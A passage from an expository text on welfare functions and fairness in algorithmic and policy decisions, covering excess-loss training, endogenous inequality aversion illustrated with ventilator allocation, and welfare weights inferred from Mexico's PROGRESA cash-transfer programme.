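A group can also have a high loss because its records contain little information. Suppose one group's loss is 0.50 and no model could get it below 0.48, while another's is 0.40 and could fall to 0.20. Worst-group training focuses on the first group, whose loss it can reduce by at most 0.02. Konti and colleagues instead minimise the largest excess loss, which is the gap between a group's loss and the lowest loss any model could achieve for that group. The excess is 0.02 for the first group and 0.20 for the second, so training focuses on the second.

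The best achievable loss is hard to estimate for small groups. At a Swiss hospital with 123 patients, the estimate was 0.237 before the researchers allowed for uncertainty and 0.027 afterwards. Konti and colleagues prove that recording more tests never raises a group's best achievable loss and may lower it. If patients in a poor district have high losses because their doctors order fewer tests, an objective based on excess loss also poses a moral problem, because it treats that disadvantage as unavoidable. Such an objective is sensible for training a model on a hospital's existing records, but the hospital may do more good by ordering the missing tests.

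Someone also has to decide how to define the groups. Suppose everyone in one neighbourhood is at 44, while in another half are at 80 and half at 20. The first neighbourhood has the lower average, 44 against 50, although all the people at 20 live in the second. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found a similar effect in the COMPAS data. They estimated how jail time would change if the score predicted recorded reoffending perfectly. The gap between Black and White defendants' average time in jail would barely change, from 23.5 days to 23.0, but the range covering the middle half of all defendants' jail times would widen from 25 days to 60. These estimates assume that defendants with the same recorded characteristics received different scores essentially at random.

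Chen and Hooker argue that a designer who applies the welfare function to individuals does not need to choose protected groups. This avoids the neighbourhood problem but requires more accurate data. Averaging losses over a group reduces the effect of recording mistakes, but the individual with the worst result may just be someone whose label is wrong.

All of these formulas except the plain sum and maximin also need a meaningful zero. If the city added 100 to everyone's welfare score, the equal housing policy would give everyone 145, and the unequal one would give scores of 180 and 120. The geometric mean for the unequal policy would then be 147, so a planner with e = 1 would switch to it although nobody's life had changed. Survival chances and years of life have a natural zero, but satisfaction ratings do not. Satisfaction ratings are also hard to compare between people, since one person's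 6 may describe the same conditions as another's 2.

### Inequality aversion that varies with the situation

With a fixed e, only proportions matter. If every number in the housing example were a tenth as large, the choice would be between 4.5 for all and a split of 8 and 2, and each value of e would rank the policies as before. Medical priorities, by contrast, can change when care becomes scarcer. Doctors often treat the sickest first in normal times, but in emergencies many guidelines, such as New York State's 2015 plan for ventilators, favour the patients whom treatment is most likely to save.

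Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, drop the condition that multiplying everyone's welfare makes no difference. In their simplest version, each person's welfare lies between 0 and 1, and society's welfare, v, is

v = (1 − v) × average + v × minimum

This measure gives the minimum more weight as society becomes better off. The welfare score v is average / (1 + average − minimum). Suppose one housing policy gives everyone a welfare level of 0.45, while another gives half the people 0.8 and the other half 0.2. The equal policy scores higher, 0.45 to 0.38. If all these levels were a tenth as high, the unequal policy would score higher, 0.049 to 0.045.

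The welfare level v appears on both sides of the equation so that the criterion used is consistent with the welfare it produces. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator, which doubles a patient's chance of survival, and two patients with chances of 10% and 50%. Its rule is to maximise the average chance if welfare is below 40%, and otherwise to maximise the lowest chance. Maximising the average gives the ventilator to the stronger patient and produces an average of 55%, which is above the threshold, so the hospital should have maximised the lowest chance. Maximising the lowest chance gives it to the weaker patient and produces a lowest chance of 20%, which is below the threshold, so the hospital should have maximised the average. Requiring v to match on both sides, and letting the criterion change gradually, removes the contradiction.

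Now suppose the hospital has 100 such patients and 30 ventilators. If 10 patients are weak, the formula gives a higher score to treating them first, which lowers expected survivors from 61 to 57 but raises the lowest chance of survival from 10% to 20%. If 20 are weak, it gives a higher score to treating the strong patients first, even though there are enough ventilators for all 20 weak patients, because treating the weak first would lower expected survivors from 57 to 49.

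If each hospital applied the formula to its own patients, a frail person would have priority in a healthy district but not in one where poverty had made more people frail, even if both hospitals had the same equipment. Echenique and colleagues apply the criterion to society as a whole, which would remove the difference between hospitals, but widespread frailty would still weaken each frail person's claim.

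They also analyse the opposite rule, which gives the worst off more priority as conditions deteriorate. Early in a pandemic, when few people are immune, it could justify vaccinating the most vulnerable first. Both rules are coherent, so there is no mathematical basis for choosing between them.

### Weights inferred from a Mexican cash-transfer programme

Officials rarely publish a value of e, but researchers can sometimes infer the weights behind an existing policy. Loan decisions alone reveal little, because nobody knows how much each applicant gains. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) used better evidence from PROGRESA, a program that began paying poor Mexican households in 1997. It ranked the households in each village by a poverty score and paid an average of about 20 US dollars a month. The government randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to start in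 1998 and made the rest wait until 2000, so researchers could measure the effects of the payments.

A household can rank highly because it benefits more or because the policy gives its benefit more weight, and the method separates the two. If household A ranks above household B and the money does A twice as much good, A's weight could be anything above half of B's. Björkegren and colleagues estimated how much different kinds of household gained in consumption, child health and school attendance, then found the weights that best explained the ranking of 7,767 households.

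The score placed indigenous households well ahead of otherwise similar ones, and they also gained much more from the money. After accounting for that larger gain, the implied weight on their welfare was 17.4% lower than on other households', with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 23% lower. Equal weights would have ranked them even higher. A new score in 2003 raised their implied weight to about 6% above other households', close to the preference that Mexican residents expressed in a 2023 survey.

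The result depends on how gains are measured and which outcomes are valued. Björkegren and colleagues measured consumption in logarithms, so an extra peso counts for more in a poor household. When they counted every peso equally, the implied weight on indigenous households became positive, though still much smaller than the ranking alone would suggest. A programme that valued only school attendance would have favoured richer households.

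Implied weights may also differ from what officials wanted if officials were mistaken about who would benefit. In that case, the estimates give them a reason to revise the score. The method is probably most useful before a programme starts, when a pilot can show who gains and officials can still change the ranking if they would not defend its weights in public.

### Who chooses the objective

Manski warns that economists sometimes pick a welfare function because it supports a policy they already favour, and then present the choice as a practical convenience. In the housing example, an adviser could justify the unequal policy by setting e at 0.4 or the equal policy by setting it at 0.6, and either value would look moderate. Publishing the break-even value of 0.5 would let readers see how much inequality aversion each policy requires.

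Manski also worries that the functions economists use are far from what people in a society want, which varies a good deal. Surveys like the Mexican one can bring the functions closer to those preferences, but they cannot settle which weights are right, because a majority may place a low weight on a minority it dislikes.

Kasy and Abebe ask who gets to choose the objective. They connect this question to ownership, because whoever controls the data and the software usually decides what the software maximises. They propose implied welfare weights as one measure of power. Suppose each place in a programme costs 6 units. If the programme accepts someone who gains 2 units, that person's gains must have a weight of at least 3 to justify the cost. If it refuses someone who would gain 12 units, that person's gains can have a weight of at most 0.5. The first person's weight is then at least six times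 the second's, even if the organisation says it treats people equally.

This is useful for detecting unequal influence, but, as in the Mexican case, a high implied weight may reflect a mistake about who benefits. It also measures only results, so it could not distinguish the landlords' association from the elected board if both gave poor tenants the same weight.

### Errors that better weights leave in place

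Weights apply to whatever the developer has chosen to measure. If a model predicts patients' spending exactly, its loss is zero in every group, so worst-group training has nothing to correct. Of two equally sick patients, the one with less access to care still spends less and misses the programme. When the same method is used to predict arrests, it improves the forecasts in the district where they are least accurate, but it does not show how much of the difference in arrests between districts comes from policing.

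Giving strong priority to the worst off can magnify an error in the records. Suppose two patients each have four chronic conditions, but doctors have recorded only three of the second patient's. A hospital scores welfare as 100 minus 20 for each recorded condition, which gives the first patient 20 and the second 40. When the inequality-aversion parameter e is 0, a small gain counts the same for both patients. It counts twice as much for the first patient when e = 1, and four times as much when e = 2. The second patient's priority relative to the first therefore falls as the hospital gives more weight to the worst off, although both have the same number of conditions.
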